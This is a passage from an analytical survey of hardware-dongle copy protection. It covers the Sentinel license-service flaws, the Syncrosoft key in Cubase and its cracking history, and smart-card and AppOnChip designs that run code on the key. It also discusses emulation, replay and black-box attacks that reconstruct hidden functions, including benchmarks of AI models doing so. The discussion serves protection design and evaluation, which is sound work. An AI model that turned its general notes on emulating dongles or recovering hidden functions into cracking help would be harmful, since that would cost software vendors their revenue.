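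The service used none of the classic defenses against overflow attacks, such as placing a marker value in memory to detect an overflow or loading the program at unpredictable addresses. Gemalto had, however, obscured the program's code with a tool that makes it hard to analyze. The researchers worked around this by fuzzing, or sending the program large amounts of malformed input and watching for failures.

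The service also listened on port 1947 for connections from other computers. When a user first plugged a Sentinel key into a computer with internet access, Windows installed the driver and the service automatically, even if the screen was locked. Installing the driver by hand, or as part of another company's software, also set the Windows firewall to allow connections to that port. The service stayed on the computer even if the customer no longer used the program that had needed it.

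A license service may need to accept connections so that a company can share one key among several computers, but this does not require every computer with a key to accept them by default. An attacker could also turn on the service's administration panel remotely and redirect the service to a server of their choice, which could expose a scrambled form of the account's password. This looked to Kaspersky like an undocumented feature. It warned that attackers could use it for hidden remote access, but did not report that anyone had done so.

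ICS-CERT's *Gemalto Sentinel License Manager*, an advisory from the US government's team for industrial security, scored seven of the flaws between 7.5 and 9.9 out of 10. The highest score went to the web interface, which was on by default and which an attacker could switch back on after the user had disabled it. ICS-CERT judged that an attack would take little skill, whereas Kaspersky noted that every attack needed several stages. The scores describe potential harm rather than damage that anyone had found, and ICS-CERT knew of no public tools for exploiting the flaws.

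Gemalto was slow to fix and explain the flaws. Kaspersky reported the first 11 in early 2017 and learned of a patch only in late June, after repeated requests. It reported three more on June 26, and Gemalto released another version on July 21 with a private notice that did not mention the flaws. Customers needed version 7.6 or later of the supporting software. Gemalto said it had told all its customers to update, but several developers who used the service contacted Kaspersky after publication and had not known about the problem.

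The update was hard to distribute partly because Gemalto's customers were software companies, while the vulnerable computers belonged to those companies' customers. A factory might never have heard of Gemalto. It would get the update only if its software supplier noticed the warning and passed it on, or if somebody at the factory happened to look for it.

Researchers later found similar problems in CodeMeter, the license software of the German dongle maker Wibu-Systems. In 2020 the security company Claroty disclosed six flaws, the worst of which was rated 10 out of 10 for severity. One let attackers forge license files, so it threatened software vendors' income as well as their customers' computers. In 2023 Wibu-Systems fixed another buffer overflow, which let a remote attacker take over a CodeMeter license server. Sentinel also had another flaw, in its Windows installer, which Thales fixed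 in version 9.16. It was less serious because an attacker already needed access to the computer.

Thales now offers Sentinel HL in a "driverless" configuration that uses drivers built into Windows, so many customers can use a key without installing supporting software, including the exposed service. A company that shares licenses over its network still needs a service to distribute them, and has to keep it up to date.

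## The Syncrosoft key in Cubase

Steinberg's Cubase, a program for recording, editing and mixing music, relied on a USB key from the German company Syncrosoft from the early 2000s until 2022. It kept the same family of dongles through many versions, so one can ask of each version whether anybody got it running without the key. That should be more informative than an advertisement for an emulator, which doesn't show how long the protection lasted before somebody broke it.

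Pirated copies of the older versions of Cubase seem to have been common, though the evidence here is a quip rather than an estimate. Wherry (2003), in *Sounding Off*, quotes the music writer Craig Anderton, who thought that if people had paid for every cracked copy, Steinberg would have been buying its new owner, Pinnacle, instead of the other way round.

### What ran on the key and what ran on the host

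*Avoid Dongle Disasters* (Walker, 2008) explains that each Syncrosoft key had a unique number and could store licenses for several products. The customer typed an activation code into a Syncrosoft utility, which contacted the company's database and downloaded the license to the key. After that, the key worked offline and on any computer. Korg, Arturia and other music companies used the same system, so a general attack on it would have exposed their products as well as Cubase.

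According to the music retailer Sweetwater's glossary entry *Syncrosoft Key*, the key also held an encrypted part of the code that a program needed to start. That is plausible, because Syncrosoft's USB device could store and run parts of a program. But in Syncrosoft's own patent application, *Method for Processing Data*, Harder, Peeters and colleagues (2004) concede that such a device is too slow for the essential parts of many programs. Cubase has to process many tracks of sound at tens of thousands of samples a second, so that work had to stay on the host computer.

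The application proposes a way to protect code that stays there. It does not use the name MCFACT, under which Syncrosoft sold its technology, but it probably describes MCFACT or a closely related technology.

The inventors wanted to stop emulators that answer from a table of recorded replies. Vendors had tried to make the table too large by sending the dongle random numbers and ignoring its answers. Attackers could log all the traffic and keep only the values that the program sent more than once, since random ones seldom repeat. The emulator could return a random number for anything else.

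Syncrosoft's method makes the program calculate with the key's responses. The key encodes a value, and the host decodes and uses it in a single step, so the decoded value never appears in memory. To do this, the developer turns both the decoding and the calculation into finite-state machines. A finite-state machine reads one symbol at a time, writes one, and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. The developer can merge two such machines into one that does the work of both.

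Here is a small example of my own devising's kind, with a code far weaker than a real one.

 Suppose the program has to double the number 3. In binary, with the lowest digit first, 3 is 1100. The key replaces each digit with a 1 if it differs from the digit before it and a 0 if it doesn't, counting an imaginary 0 at the start, and so returns 1010. The host then runs this merged machine, starting in state A:

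| State | Reads | Writes | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | A |
| A | 1 | 0 | B |
| B | 0 | 1 | B |
| B | 1 | 1 | A |

It reads 1010 and writes 0110, which is 6. The host has doubled the number without first writing down a 3.

Anyone could work out what a table with four rows does, and the 6 is in plain sight. Harder and colleagues therefore encode the results too, differently for each operation, and recommend randomly generated machines with many more states. The price is size, because the numbers of states can multiply. An addition needs a decoder for each of its two inputs, an adder with two states to remember the carry, and an encoder for the result. If each decoder and the encoder had 50 states, the merged machine could need

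50 × 50 × 2 × 50 = 250,000 states

so a developer would have to choose which operations to protect.

Deleting the call to the key doesn't help an attacker, because the merged operation still expects encoded input. The attacker has to either work out what the operation does and write a version that takes unencoded input, or imitate the key. The protection depends on the host's decoder being hard to separate from the merged table. The decoder reverses the key's encoding, so anyone who could separate it could work out the encoding and build an emulator.

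Harder and colleagues say that it often is, and that in many cases it may be NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every instance quickly. They give no proof for their own machines, and even if a problem is hard in general, the instances in a particular product can be easy. Another reason for some caution is a 1995 paper they cite, by Feng Bao and Yoshihide Igarashi, on breaking an encryption system built from finite-state machines, though that attack may not work on Syncrosoft's design.

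### Waiting for the key

Calls to the key took time, and Cubase seems to have made many of them. In the Steinberg forum thread *Version of Cubase that does not use the dongle*, one user complained that SX2, SX3 and early releases of Cubase 4 made so many calls that many audio operations became slow, especially in complex projects. Another remembered waiting three or four seconds after clicking a button, and said that recordings of the traffic had proved the key caused the delay.

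These are recollections from annoyed customers, but Walker gives them some support. He advised owners of keys made before 2004 to move their licenses to the newer, shorter model because it could make some programs more responsive. The second forum user also said the delays had improved. So both the key and Cubase's use of it probably changed between versions, which makes it harder to tell how any one change affected security.

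Some customers thought cracked copies ran better. In *any virtual dongle software for a legally owned dongle*, Mbira reported that his purchased copy of Cubase 5 was slower and less stable than the cracked version he had used for years. But the cracked version was older, so the key may not have caused the difference.

### Which versions people cracked

H2O, a group that cracked music software, released a version of Cubase SX3 that ran without the Syncrosoft key. Steinberg began selling SX3 in 2004, but it is poorly documented when H2O released its version, how the group made it and how much work it took. Any estimate of the hours spent would have to come from H2O, which had an obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

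The missing date matters less than the missing details of how H2O cracked SX3, which would show whether H2O emulated the key or patched the program. It is also unclear how much of SX3 Steinberg protected with MCFACT. The crack is therefore good evidence against SX3's protection as a whole, but weak evidence against the method in the patent application.

H2O may then have lost interest. In a mailing-list exchange from February 2007, Lee (2007) quotes another Linux user who wrote that H2O and similar groups no longer bothered with challenging programs, such as recent versions of Cubase. Cubase 4 was about five months old at the time. If the remark was right, Cubase 4 might have survived because its protection was good, because few capable people tried to break it, or because the good protection discouraged them from trying.

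Steinberg bought Syncrosoft's technology, know-how and development team in December 2008 for an undisclosed sum. Sonicstate's *Steinberg And Syncrosoft Deal* (2008) reports that Steinberg planned to offer the system, called eLicenser, to other companies and to keep using MCFACT. Cubase 5 followed in January 2009 and was also cracked.

The best evidence of how Cubase 5 was cracked comes from the developer of Nexus, a software synthesizer that used the same protection. The developer wrote that the crackers had exploited an oversight affecting every protected product, and that a new version of the protection's software toolkit fixed it about a month later. A non-disclosure agreement prevented the developer from describing the oversight. The crackers reportedly said they had found it by luck.

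By the same account, Nexus lost 60 to 65% of its revenue overnight and took two to three years to recover. The developer was recommending Steinberg's dongle to others at the time, so he had little reason to exaggerate its failure. His figures are unusually direct evidence that a crack can cost a vendor money, although he published no accounts and other things may have affected sales.

It is less clear how long Cubase 5 went uncracked. A contributor to *Anti-Piracy*, a discussion among audio developers, said it was more than a year. The developer of Nexus dated his own product's last crack to the middle or end of 2009, less than a year after Cubase 5 came out. Both accounts could be right if the crackers released the Nexus crack first.

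Claims about later versions contradict each other. In *Steinberg's dongle alternative coming*, another thread on Steinberg's forum, one user wrote that people had cracked every version since the days of the parallel port, and another seemed to think that Cubase 7 had lasted only a few days. A reply, apparently from a Steinberg employee, said that some cracked copies of Cubase 7 would start, or even give access to parts of the program, but that he knew of none that fully worked. This would explain the disagreement, since a user who saw a cracked copy start might think the protection had failed.

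| Version | Released | Evidence that it ran without the key |
|---|---|---|
| SX3 | 2004 | H2O's release, with few reliable details |
| 4 | 2006 | Contradictory forum claims |
| 5 | 2009 | Good, including the account from the developer of Nexus |
| 6 | 2011 | Passing forum claims |
| 7 | 2012 | Partial cracks, but no confirmed complete one |
| 8 and 8.5 | 2014 and 2015 | None firm |

Around 2016, a user in *Cubase on Steam instead of dongle* claimed that nobody had cracked a full version since 2009. The reply about Cubase 7 fits that claim, but it came from an employee with a reason to defend his company's product, and neither man could have known about every copy shared privately. There is no good evidence on whether the last versions that used the key, up to Cubase 11 in 2020, were cracked.

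### How much one product can show

The table alone doesn't show that the key was a success after 2009. Steinberg repaired a known hole, and several years seem to have passed without another complete crack. But pirates who only wanted a free copy of Cubase already had version 5, so they had less reason to spend months on version 6. The crackers' skills and interests may also have changed.

The Windows and Mac versions of Nexus used the same key. According to the developer of Nexus, nobody ever cracked Nexus 2 on the Mac, and the Windows crack worked only with the 32-bit version. The key's hardware cannot explain that difference. Either the software around the key was harder to attack on the Mac, or fewer people tried.

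The developer of Nexus considered iLok, a rival dongle that many audio companies used, easier to remove than Steinberg's system because vendors could wrap iLok around a finished program, whereas Steinberg's system required them to write protection into their own code. A developer in *Anti-Piracy* added his own protection against tampering after crackers broke the original iLok and exposed several of his company's plug-ins. These accounts make it plausible that careful integration helped Cubase, but the two systems differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of integration.

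### Why Steinberg dropped it

Steinberg announced on March 4, 2021 that it would stop using dongles, and a year later it released Cubase 12 without the eLicenser code. Benjamin Timms, who led the company's research and development in the UK, wrote in *Steinberg License System Change from Dongle to Cloud Service* that the company made the change because dongles were impractical for musicians who travel, customers could lose them, and making and shipping them produced waste. Customers now sign in to an account and can activate a license on three computers.

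Timms did not mention piracy, so the withdrawal is poor evidence that the key had failed as protection. But the key could be expensive for customers. In 2008, according to Walker, Steinberg insisted that anyone whose dongle was lost or stolen buy the software again. Some older plug-ins still needed the key when Steinberg ended the system, and the company could not easily rebuild them. In 2023 it was still considering how the remaining dongle owners could use their software after it switched off the eLicenser servers.

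## Smart-card dongles that store and run program code

Syncrosoft's key was too slow to run most of Cubase, so the company had to disguise code that stayed on the host computer. Other designers looked for a piece of a program small enough to run inside a slow device and important enough that the program would be useless without it.

### The Chorley patent

In *Software protection device* (1987), Chorley, Elsom and colleagues patented a tamper-resistant box with its own processor. They had filed for a British patent in August 1984, according to the patent's European version (1986). They saw that attackers could patch out the checks in ordinary dongle-protected programs, but that running the whole program on a secure processor like Best's would leave the host's processor with little to do. They therefore encrypted one important module and left the rest on the host.

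The vendor encrypts the module with DES, a standard cipher at the time, and encrypts the DES key with a public key. The box holds the matching private key in battery-powered memory, which loses its contents if an intruder breaks the power connection. This is key wrapping, but the box also runs the module after decrypting it, so the host never needs a readable copy.

Because the box runs outside code, an attacker could send it a program that reads out its keys. Chorley and colleagues added an electronic switch to guard against this. When the box starts, its processor can reach the keys but can follow only a fixed series of instructions, which decrypt the module. The last instruction flips the switch to disconnect the keys, and then the module runs. Reconnecting the keys resets the processor and starts the fixed series again.

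The vendor must also make sure that a customer's public key belongs to a real box. A customer who generated their own key pair would know the private key and could decrypt the module without a box. Chorley and colleagues proposed a licensing authority that would issue the keys so that vendors could check them.

Rainbow Technologies, the maker of Sentinel, later criticized this design in its own patent, *Software protection device and method*. In it, Pavlin, Sotoodeh and colleagues objected that the switch protected the keys but left the decrypted module in unprotected memory inside the box, where the host could reach it. Chorley and colleagues had written that the module usually could not be obtained from the box. Rainbow had a reason to be severe, since it had to show that its invention improved on earlier ones, but the objection is plausible. Rainbow's design used a memory manager to control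 access to each part of the dongle's memory. One version had 128 bytes of working memory and just 90 bytes of permanent memory for the developer, although an extra chip could add more.

Because so little code fit on the card, the choice of module was critical. Chorley and colleagues had already warned that an attacker who could deduce the module's function from the rest of the program could write a replacement.

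### Fortress, Rockey and Guardant Code

By 2010, smart-card chips gave developers much more room for code. That March, the dongle company KeyLok added the ability to run code inside its Fortress dongle, a feature that the product catalog DirectIndustry lists as CodeVault. SecureIDNews' *Keylok uses ‘hackproof’ smart card hardware for new dongle* (2010) reported that developers could move up to 10,000 lines of code into the device. The article attributed to KeyLok the claim that nobody could copy the software and run it on another computer, but it mentioned no test that would justify the word "hackproof".

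The Chinese company FEITIAN launched the Rockey6 Smart Plus two months later (FEITIAN, 2010). It had 64 KB of memory, whereas the previous model had about 40 KB left after the developer loaded the libraries for encryption and decimal arithmetic. Ten thousand lines of code would average about 6.5 bytes each in 64 KB, so KeyLok's figure is probably an upper limit.

FEITIAN's Rockey dongle runs the developer's functions on a virtual machine, software that imitates a processor. FEITIAN says on its product page, *C51 VM*, that moving functions into the dongle can provide "absolute protection" because a copied program lacks them. A copy does lack those functions, but the protection is absolute only if nobody can rewrite them.

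Guardant Code, a dongle from the Russian company Guardant, also lets developers put their own algorithms inside it. Developers must write or adapt the code for the dongle, and a Guardant tool then converts it into an encrypted, digitally signed file. Guardant says this protects the file against analysis and forgery, so developers can send customers new code over a public network.

### One call, step by step

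Suppose the vendor of the beam program stores its formula in a Guardant Code dongle. When an engineer uses the program:

1. The engineer enters a length of 4.
2. The program calls GrdCodeRun, Guardant's library function for running stored code, and passes it the length.
3. The dongle calculates 840/4 − 3 × 4 = 198 in its own memory.
4. The program receives 198 and prints it as the load.

Guardant explains that developers usually gave older dongles made-up data to convert, because the program's real data did not suit the dongles' built-in functions. The program often used the answer only to compare it with an expected value, which took just one or two processor instructions. In the beam program, the dongle's answer, 198, is the result the engineer needs. The program does not test whether it is correct, so an attacker has no test to patch.

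Real data also vary more than made-up data, which makes recorded answers less useful to an emulator, but a single input may not vary enough. If the beam program accepts lengths from 1 to 20 meters in steps of a millimeter, it can send the dongle only 19,001 different values. An attacker with a genuine dongle that answers 20 queries a second could record all the answers in about 16 minutes. If each query combined three such inputs, recording all the answers would take nearly 11,000 years.

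The developer can also waste the dongle's abilities:

```
if run_in_dongle(42) != 1764:
    stop("No dongle present")
```

The dongle runs real code here to square the number, but the program needs the result only for a check. An attacker can patch that check as easily as one that tests whether the dongle is present. Guardant's argument applies only to an algorithm that is "properly selected and correctly implemented", so it does not cover mistakes like this.

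### SmartProt: code that visits the card

If a vendor loads the code into a dongle before sale, the dongle's memory limits how much code the vendor can hide, and customers may need a different dongle for each program. *A Framework for Secure Execution of Software*, published in 2004 by Maña, Lopez and colleagues at the University of Málaga, describes a system called SmartProt that avoids both problems. SmartProt keeps the hidden sections of the program in encrypted form on the customer's disk. The program sends each section to a smart card when that section is needed, and the card decrypts it, runs it and may return a result. Because the card holds one section at a time, each section can use all the space available for code, and a program can have any number of sections.

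To prepare a program, the vendor translates the chosen sections into a compact language for the card and encrypts them with a random key. The vendor also obfuscates the rest of the program to hide what the encrypted sections are for. Each customer then gets a license that only their card can decrypt, which contains the random key and any limits on use. People can copy the program freely, and one card can store licenses for several programs.

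As with Chorley's box, an attacker could try to send the card a section of code that reads out its memory. Maña and colleagues thought this impossible because only the vendor and the cards had the key needed to encrypt a section. Their conclusion is too strong, because some encryption methods let an attacker change a message predictably without being able to read it. A digital signature, which Guardant uses, would let the card detect the change.

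Chevallier-Mames, Naccache and colleagues went further in *How to Disembed a Program?* and designed a card with no program memory. The host sends the card signed instructions as the card needs them. They proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a forged program could not reveal or change the card's secret key. But they wanted to make cards easier to update, not to hide the program, so the host can read every instruction and the design would not protect the beam formula.

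Their work also shows how a card can leak a secret without sending it. If a card holds a secret number *u* and a program makes it jump to instruction 1000 + *u*, the card has to request that instruction from the host, which can then subtract 1000 to get *u*. Their card therefore checks the signatures before it makes a jump that depends on secret data. SmartProt sends a whole section at once, which hides the jumps inside it from the host.

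SmartProt cards also keep some results between calls, which makes it harder to guess what a section does or to share a card. Suppose the card adds each length it receives to a running total. One copy of the program sends 4 and then 6, and should get back 10. If a second computer uses the same card and sends 10 in between, the second copy gets 14 instead of 10, and the first gets 20. This is a neater way to deter card sharing than Aura and Gollmann's suggestion of giving the program direct access to the reader, though people could still take turns with the card.

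If a customer's card is stolen or destroyed, the vendor issues a new license for free, which is much more generous than Steinberg's policy of making customers buy the program again. But a customer who falsely reported a theft would apparently end up with two working cards, because the old card works offline and the vendor cannot delete its license.

SmartProt's main drawback is that it takes time. Maña and colleagues identified communication as the main bottleneck for programs that use smart cards, and SmartProt has to send code as well as data. They gave speeds of 9.8 kilobits per second for a standard card and 256 kilobits per second for a newer USB card, so sending a 6 KB section would take about 5 seconds with the standard card and 0.2 seconds with the USB card. They thought vendors could find an acceptable balance between speed and security, but left the efficiency results to Maña's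 doctoral thesis.

### What a simulated card cost in Kaunas

In the master's thesis *Programų apsaugos, naudojant lustines korteles, metodo sudarymas ir tyrimas* (Kaunas University of Technology, 2013), Kreickamas developed a method based on SmartProt and measured its speed. Kreickamas simulated the card with a second program on the same laptop, restricted to one of the processor's two cores to partly offset the difference between a laptop and a real card.

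The hidden module was about 6 KB long and solved a differential equation, producing 1,000 values. The program took about 100 milliseconds without protection and about 400 with it, divided as follows:

| Task | Share of run time |
|---|---|
| Running the module | 59.37% |
| Encrypting, decrypting and sending messages | 14.88% |
| Decrypting the license | 14.33% |
| Decrypting the module | 2.00% |
| Everything else | 9.42% |

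The choice of cipher for the module hardly mattered. Triple DES, the slowest cipher Kreickamas tried, decrypted the module in 10.4 milliseconds, and the fastest took 7.9. Kreickamas concluded that a vendor might as well choose any secure cipher and use its longest key. The license was only a few lines of text but took about seven times as long to decrypt as the module, because it used RSA, a much slower public-key method.

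Running the module caused most of the delay in the simulation, taking about 237 milliseconds. Kreickamas estimated that a card's processor was 40 to 50 times slower than the laptop's, so the module would need roughly 10 to 12 seconds on a real card. Customers might tolerate that delay once a day, but not every time they clicked a button.

The figure for messages is less useful because the messages never left the laptop. On the slower connection that Maña and colleagues describe, sending the module once would take more than ten times as long as the whole simulated run. Decryption would probably still take a small part of the total time, as Kreickamas expected, but communication could take a much larger share.

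A vendor who tries to save time by hiding only a little code may end up hiding much more. Kreickamas gives an example in which a method by Chaumette, Ly and Tabary for selecting the code to hide picked eight lines of a nine-line program to protect one line and one variable. A less detailed analysis would select fewer lines but give weaker protection.

Kreickamas also tied each license to one computer. The program collects details such as the screen resolution, computer name and disk size, and the card compares them with those in the license. This might stop colleagues from sharing a card reader, but an attacker who controls the computer can make it report the details in the license.

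### Breaks of the card and breaks of the program

To break a code-executing dongle, an attacker has to extract the code from the chip or work out what it does. Getting a program to run without the dongle is less of an achievement if the developer put nothing important inside it. Reports of cracks often don't make clear which of these happened, and some are about other devices.

Before KeyLok advertised Fortress as hackproof, the security company IOActive cut open an earlier KeyLok dongle with a craft knife. IOActive's *The KEYLOK USB Dongle. Little. Green. And dead before it was born!* (2007) reports that there was no attempt to conceal anything inside and that an attacker could easily duplicate the circuit. This is a good reason to distrust KeyLok's advertising, but it isn't evidence that anyone could read code from the smart-card chip in Fortress.

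*Pushing The Envelope* examines the LC, a budget dongle from the Chinese company Senselock. The LC has 2 KB of memory, a fixed AES key and an envelope for 32-bit Windows programs. Unlike Senselock's more expensive Elite models, it cannot run a developer's code, so a weakness in its envelope would reveal little about how well an Elite dongle hides a function.

People were also interested in cracking programs that used Senselock's Sense4 dongle. In January 2007, yaoyuan (2007) posted a basic guide, *SENSE4加密锁浅析之基础篇*, on a Chinese forum, noting that the forum had little information about the dongle. The guide begins with the library calls a program makes to find a Sense4, much as the attackers in the Kaunas presence-check experiment first looked for calls to their dongle's library.

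In another case, a user offered a reward for a copy of a Senselock Elite 4S dongle or for a version of the protected program that ran without it. The program checked for the dongle only at startup, and the user could then unplug it and keep working. Somebody supplied modified versions, at least one of which apparently ran on the user's laptop without the dongle. Because the original program kept working with the dongle unplugged, it could not have depended on code inside the dongle, so the strength of the chip made no difference.

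The evidence for the strength of Fortress and Rockey comes mainly from their makers. KeyLok claims "hackproof" security and FEITIAN claims "absolute protection", but these claims are no substitute for research. Liutkevicius and colleagues expected code-executing dongles to be hard to break and named KeyLok and Rockey as examples, but called for more research into how secure they were.

There seems to be no public account, in English or Russian, of anyone breaking Guardant Code. This is consistent with Guardant's argument, but it could also mean that few skilled people have attacked the dongle, or that some have broken it without publishing their methods. A vendor whose program had been cracked would have little reason to announce it, and outsiders couldn't blame Guardant without knowing what code the vendor had put in the dongle.

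## Sentinel AppOnChip: encrypted code sent to the key to run

AppOnChip, a feature of Thales' Sentinel HL dongles, works much like SmartProt. The program stores its hidden code encrypted on the host's disk and sends it to the dongle to run. SafeNet (2013), which then owned Sentinel, announced the feature that September. Its technology chief for software licensing, Michael Zunke, said many vendors had avoided this level of protection because it took "cumbersome" manual work. With AppOnChip, a developer picks functions from a list and a tool moves them without changing the source code.

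### From the program file to the dongle

The tool is part of Sentinel's envelope. Thales' *Enhancing Protection With "AppOnChip"* explains what it does to a native Windows program, meaning one compiled to processor instructions:

1. The tool locates the program's functions with a map file, a list the compiler writes of where each function sits. Without a map file it finds only the functions that the program makes available to other programs.
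2. It searches those functions for fragments the dongle could run, and the developer decides which functions to protect.
3. It cuts the fragments out and puts a piece of transition code in their place.
4. It encrypts and signs the fragments with a key specific to the vendor, and saves them in the program file.
5. When the customer's program calls a protected function, the host uploads the encrypted fragment to the dongle.
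6. The dongle decrypts the fragment, runs it on a virtual machine and returns the output.

The beam program would then look roughly like this:

```
length = read_number()
print(run_on_dongle(5E 07 B1 4C ..., length))
```

The bytes are the encrypted load formula. They resemble the bytes in the key-holding version of the program, but the dongle now returns only the calculated load instead of returning the decrypted formula to the host.

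As with SmartProt, this gets around the dongle's small memory. Three Norwegian inventors had described the same solution for a smart-card system from the company Sospita. *Process for compiling and executing software applications in a multi-processor environment* (Gorancic, Carlsen and Hammerstad, 2006) gives an example in which a chip with 16 KB of memory runs 25 KB of hidden code, because the host sends the code in blocks of 10 KB and 15 KB. The chip deletes old blocks when it needs room for a new one.

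AppOnChip also makes updates easier, because each new version of the program includes its own encrypted fragments. If the code were stored in the dongle, a vendor who improved a hidden function would have to update every customer's dongle. SafeNet advertised that AppOnChip required no such updates.

A program that uses AppOnChip will not run with a software key, so an attacker cannot use one to avoid the chip. An attacker could presumably do that with HASP SRM.

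In October 2021 Thales extended AppOnChip to programs for .NET, Microsoft's platform for C# and related languages, according to Thales' *New Features, Enhancements, and Changes*. These programs probably have the most to gain from it, because they are so easy to decompile, and a decompiler can't read a function that exists on the host only as encrypted bytes.

### What it costs in speed

The dongle's processor is much slower than the host's, so Thales advises developers not to protect time-critical functions. Uploading code to the dongle also takes time. According to Thales' *Protecting With AppOnChip (NG Engine)*, the dongle can hold the code of only one function at a time. If the program calls the same function again, the dongle runs it immediately, but calling a different function requires uploading that function's code in place of the first.

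The order of the calls can therefore matter more than their number. If an upload takes 0.05 seconds and a program alternates between two protected functions, calling each 1,000 times, every call replaces the other function, and the 2,000 uploads take 100 seconds. Making all the calls to one function before starting on the other would require only two uploads, which take 0.1 seconds. People sharing a dongle over a network can cause the same repeated uploads even without a loop, because their copies of the program may call different functions at the same time.

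Thales offers a profiling mode to help developers weigh speed against security. The developer uses a test version of the program as a customer would, and the program counts how often each eligible fragment runs. The tool then adjusts its selection of functions, according to Thales' *AppOnChip (.NET)*. The count measures how often the dongle would have to run a function, but not how hard the function is to guess or how many uploads it would take, which depends on the order of the calls.

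### The attacks behind Thales' advice

Thales writes that protected fragments are "never exposed" in a way that would let a cracker analyze them. In *V-Clock Module*, a page on optional features, Thales says more precisely that AppOnChip limits reverse engineering to "black box analysis only". This means an attacker cannot read the code, but can choose inputs and look at outputs. Thales' recommendations for choosing functions imply that this can be enough, and that sometimes an attacker needs even less.

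Thales recommends protecting functions essential to the program's main purpose, and sees little benefit in protecting secondary ones such as license checks. If the vendor of the beam program moved only the license check into the dongle, an attacker could delete the call to it and still calculate loads. The tool can't be relied on to identify the functions customers bought the program for, so the developer has to review its suggestions.

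Following the advice to protect functions that process the user's data, rather than constant data, defends against replay. If the beam program uses the dongle to unpack the same table of steel grades each time it starts, an attacker can record the unpacked table once and have the program load the recording.

Functions from an earlier release are a poor choice because, if version 1 of the beam program contained the formula in readable form, an attacker can copy it into version 2 and ignore the dongle. Such functions are hard to avoid, since the core functions of an established program are often its oldest. A vendor could revise a function before hiding it, but an attacker could still learn most of what to look for from the old code.

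Thales also notes that larger blocks of code are harder to guess but take longer to upload. It recommends protecting many functions, which gives the attacker more work and makes it more likely that some of them meet the other conditions. Because the key has room for only one function at a time, protecting more of them also means more uploads.

### How many calls it takes to learn a function

An attacker with a genuine dongle can alter the host program to call a protected function with any input, and can record every answer if there are few enough possible inputs. These are the times for a dongle that answers 100 calls a second, an assumed speed:

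| Size of input | Possible inputs | Time to record every answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 byte | 256 | 2.6 seconds |
| 2 bytes | 65,536 | 11 minutes |
| 4 bytes | 4.3 billion | 1.4 years |
| 8 bytes (64 bits) | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 5.8 billion years |

Ten dongles would reduce the 1.4 years to about 50 days, but no realistic number would help with the last row.

But a large input does not protect a function whose form the attacker can guess, as with the beam formula. Suppose the attacker suspects that a function with a 64-bit input is linear, with the form *f*(*x*) = *ax* + *b*. The dongle returns 12 for an input of 0 and 19 for an input of 1. Then

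*b* = 12

*a* + *b* = 19

so *a* = 7, and the function is 7*x* + 12. The attacker has replaced 5.8 billion years of calls with two calls, which take a fiftieth of a second. A third call can test the guess: an input of 1,000 should return 7,012.

A guess that matches the function on a few inputs may still be wrong on others. The function might return something different for *x* = 48,213,377, and an attacker could try millions of random inputs without finding out. But the copy works well enough for customers who never enter that number.

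### When recorded answers are enough

O'Donnell, Suh and colleagues (2006), in *Memoization Attacks and Copy Protection in Partitioned Applications*, built an attack on this observation. In their example, a hidden function computes *x* to the power *p*. An attacker whose users only need cubes can write *x*³ and ignore all other powers.

The attack records the inputs and outputs of a hidden procedure while the genuine program runs, then replaces the procedure with a lookup table. This doesn't require working out what the procedure does. If the copied program later supplies an input that is missing from the table, it stops.

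For an attacker who knows nothing about the procedure, they argue that no other method does better. In a simplified form of their calculation, the procedure has *N* equally likely inputs, the attacker has recorded *L* of them, and each output is one of *k* equally likely values. The chance of answering the next call correctly is

*P* = *L*/*N* + (1 − *L*/*N*) × 1/*k*

where the second term is the chance of a lucky guess. With 200 of 256 inputs recorded and outputs of one byte, *P* is about 78%. The chance of getting 20 calls in a row right is then under 1%, so a partial table looks nearly useless.

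Real programs are easier to attack because some inputs are more likely than others. O'Donnell and colleagues tested this on gzip, a file compression program, using a simulated secure processor instead of a dongle. They ran gzip on up to four files to fill the table, then tried to compress a fifth, unrelated file without the hidden procedure.

One procedure, bi_reverse, was 11 lines of assembly code. The table had answers for 38% of the calls to it after one file and 97% (1,741 of 1,797) after four. Another procedure, huft_build, was 438 lines long, and the table had no answers for any of the 27 calls to it.

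This supports Thales' remark about larger blocks, but other factors mattered too. In a program that analyzes the grammar of sentences, a 123-line procedure yielded 33% of its answers on one file and none on another. Another procedure in that program ran only while the program loaded its dictionary, which was the same every time. O'Donnell and colleagues replaced that procedure completely with about 3 MB of recordings, which is the replay attack that Thales warns about.

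A copy that can answer 97% of calls would still fail at the first of the 56 missing answers. But the researchers deliberately gave their attacker no understanding of the program. In gzip, bi_reverse reverses the order of the bits in a short code. Anyone who recognized that from a few recorded answers could write a perfect replacement in a few lines. O'Donnell and colleagues acknowledge that human intuition, which they could not model, is often the most important factor in such attacks.

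They also suggest a test for developers, which is to run the program on more and more data and count the distinct inputs that reach the function. If the count levels off, as it did for bi_reverse, a recording will probably work. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the function is safe, but the test checks for a danger that Thales' profiling would miss because it counts calls rather than distinct inputs.

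### Automating the guesswork

Researchers have also tried to automate the guessing. *Sciduction* (2012) describes a method for recovering the logic of malicious programs whose code is deliberately obscured. Without reading the code, the method builds a new program from the original's outputs for a small number of inputs. The number of inputs needed depends on what the program does, not on how well its code is disguised. By the same reasoning, the encryption in AppOnChip stops an attacker from reading a simple function but doesn't increase the number of calls needed to work it out.

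AI models can reconstruct some hidden functions from their inputs and outputs. *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 1,114 Python functions of 2 to 74 lines. For each function, a model could see at most 30 pairs of inputs and outputs, and could have its attempt compared with the original twice. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, reconstructed 52.7% of the functions when their names were hidden and 59.5% when they were shown. A descriptive name left in the host program could help an attacker in the same way.

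These results probably understate the present danger to short functions. The models date from early 2025 or before, and an attacker with a dongle, making 100 calls a second, would get 360,000 answers an hour instead of 30. However, the test functions came from programming exercises, and the purpose of a fragment of a commercial program may be harder to recognize.

Functions that keep results between calls, as SmartProt's can, are harder to reconstruct. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) gave AI agents 18 circuits to rebuild, many of whose outputs depended on internal state. The agents could send signals to a circuit's pins and observe the response. Their designs scored 28.3% on average when the agents knew only the pins' directions and widths, and 31.8% when they were also told the circuit's function. These scores can't be compared with CodeARC's success rates because rebuilding a circuit is a different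 task, but they suggest that memory between calls is a useful defense. Functions like the beam formula lack this defense because their results depend only on the current input.

### Restricting what an attacker can ask

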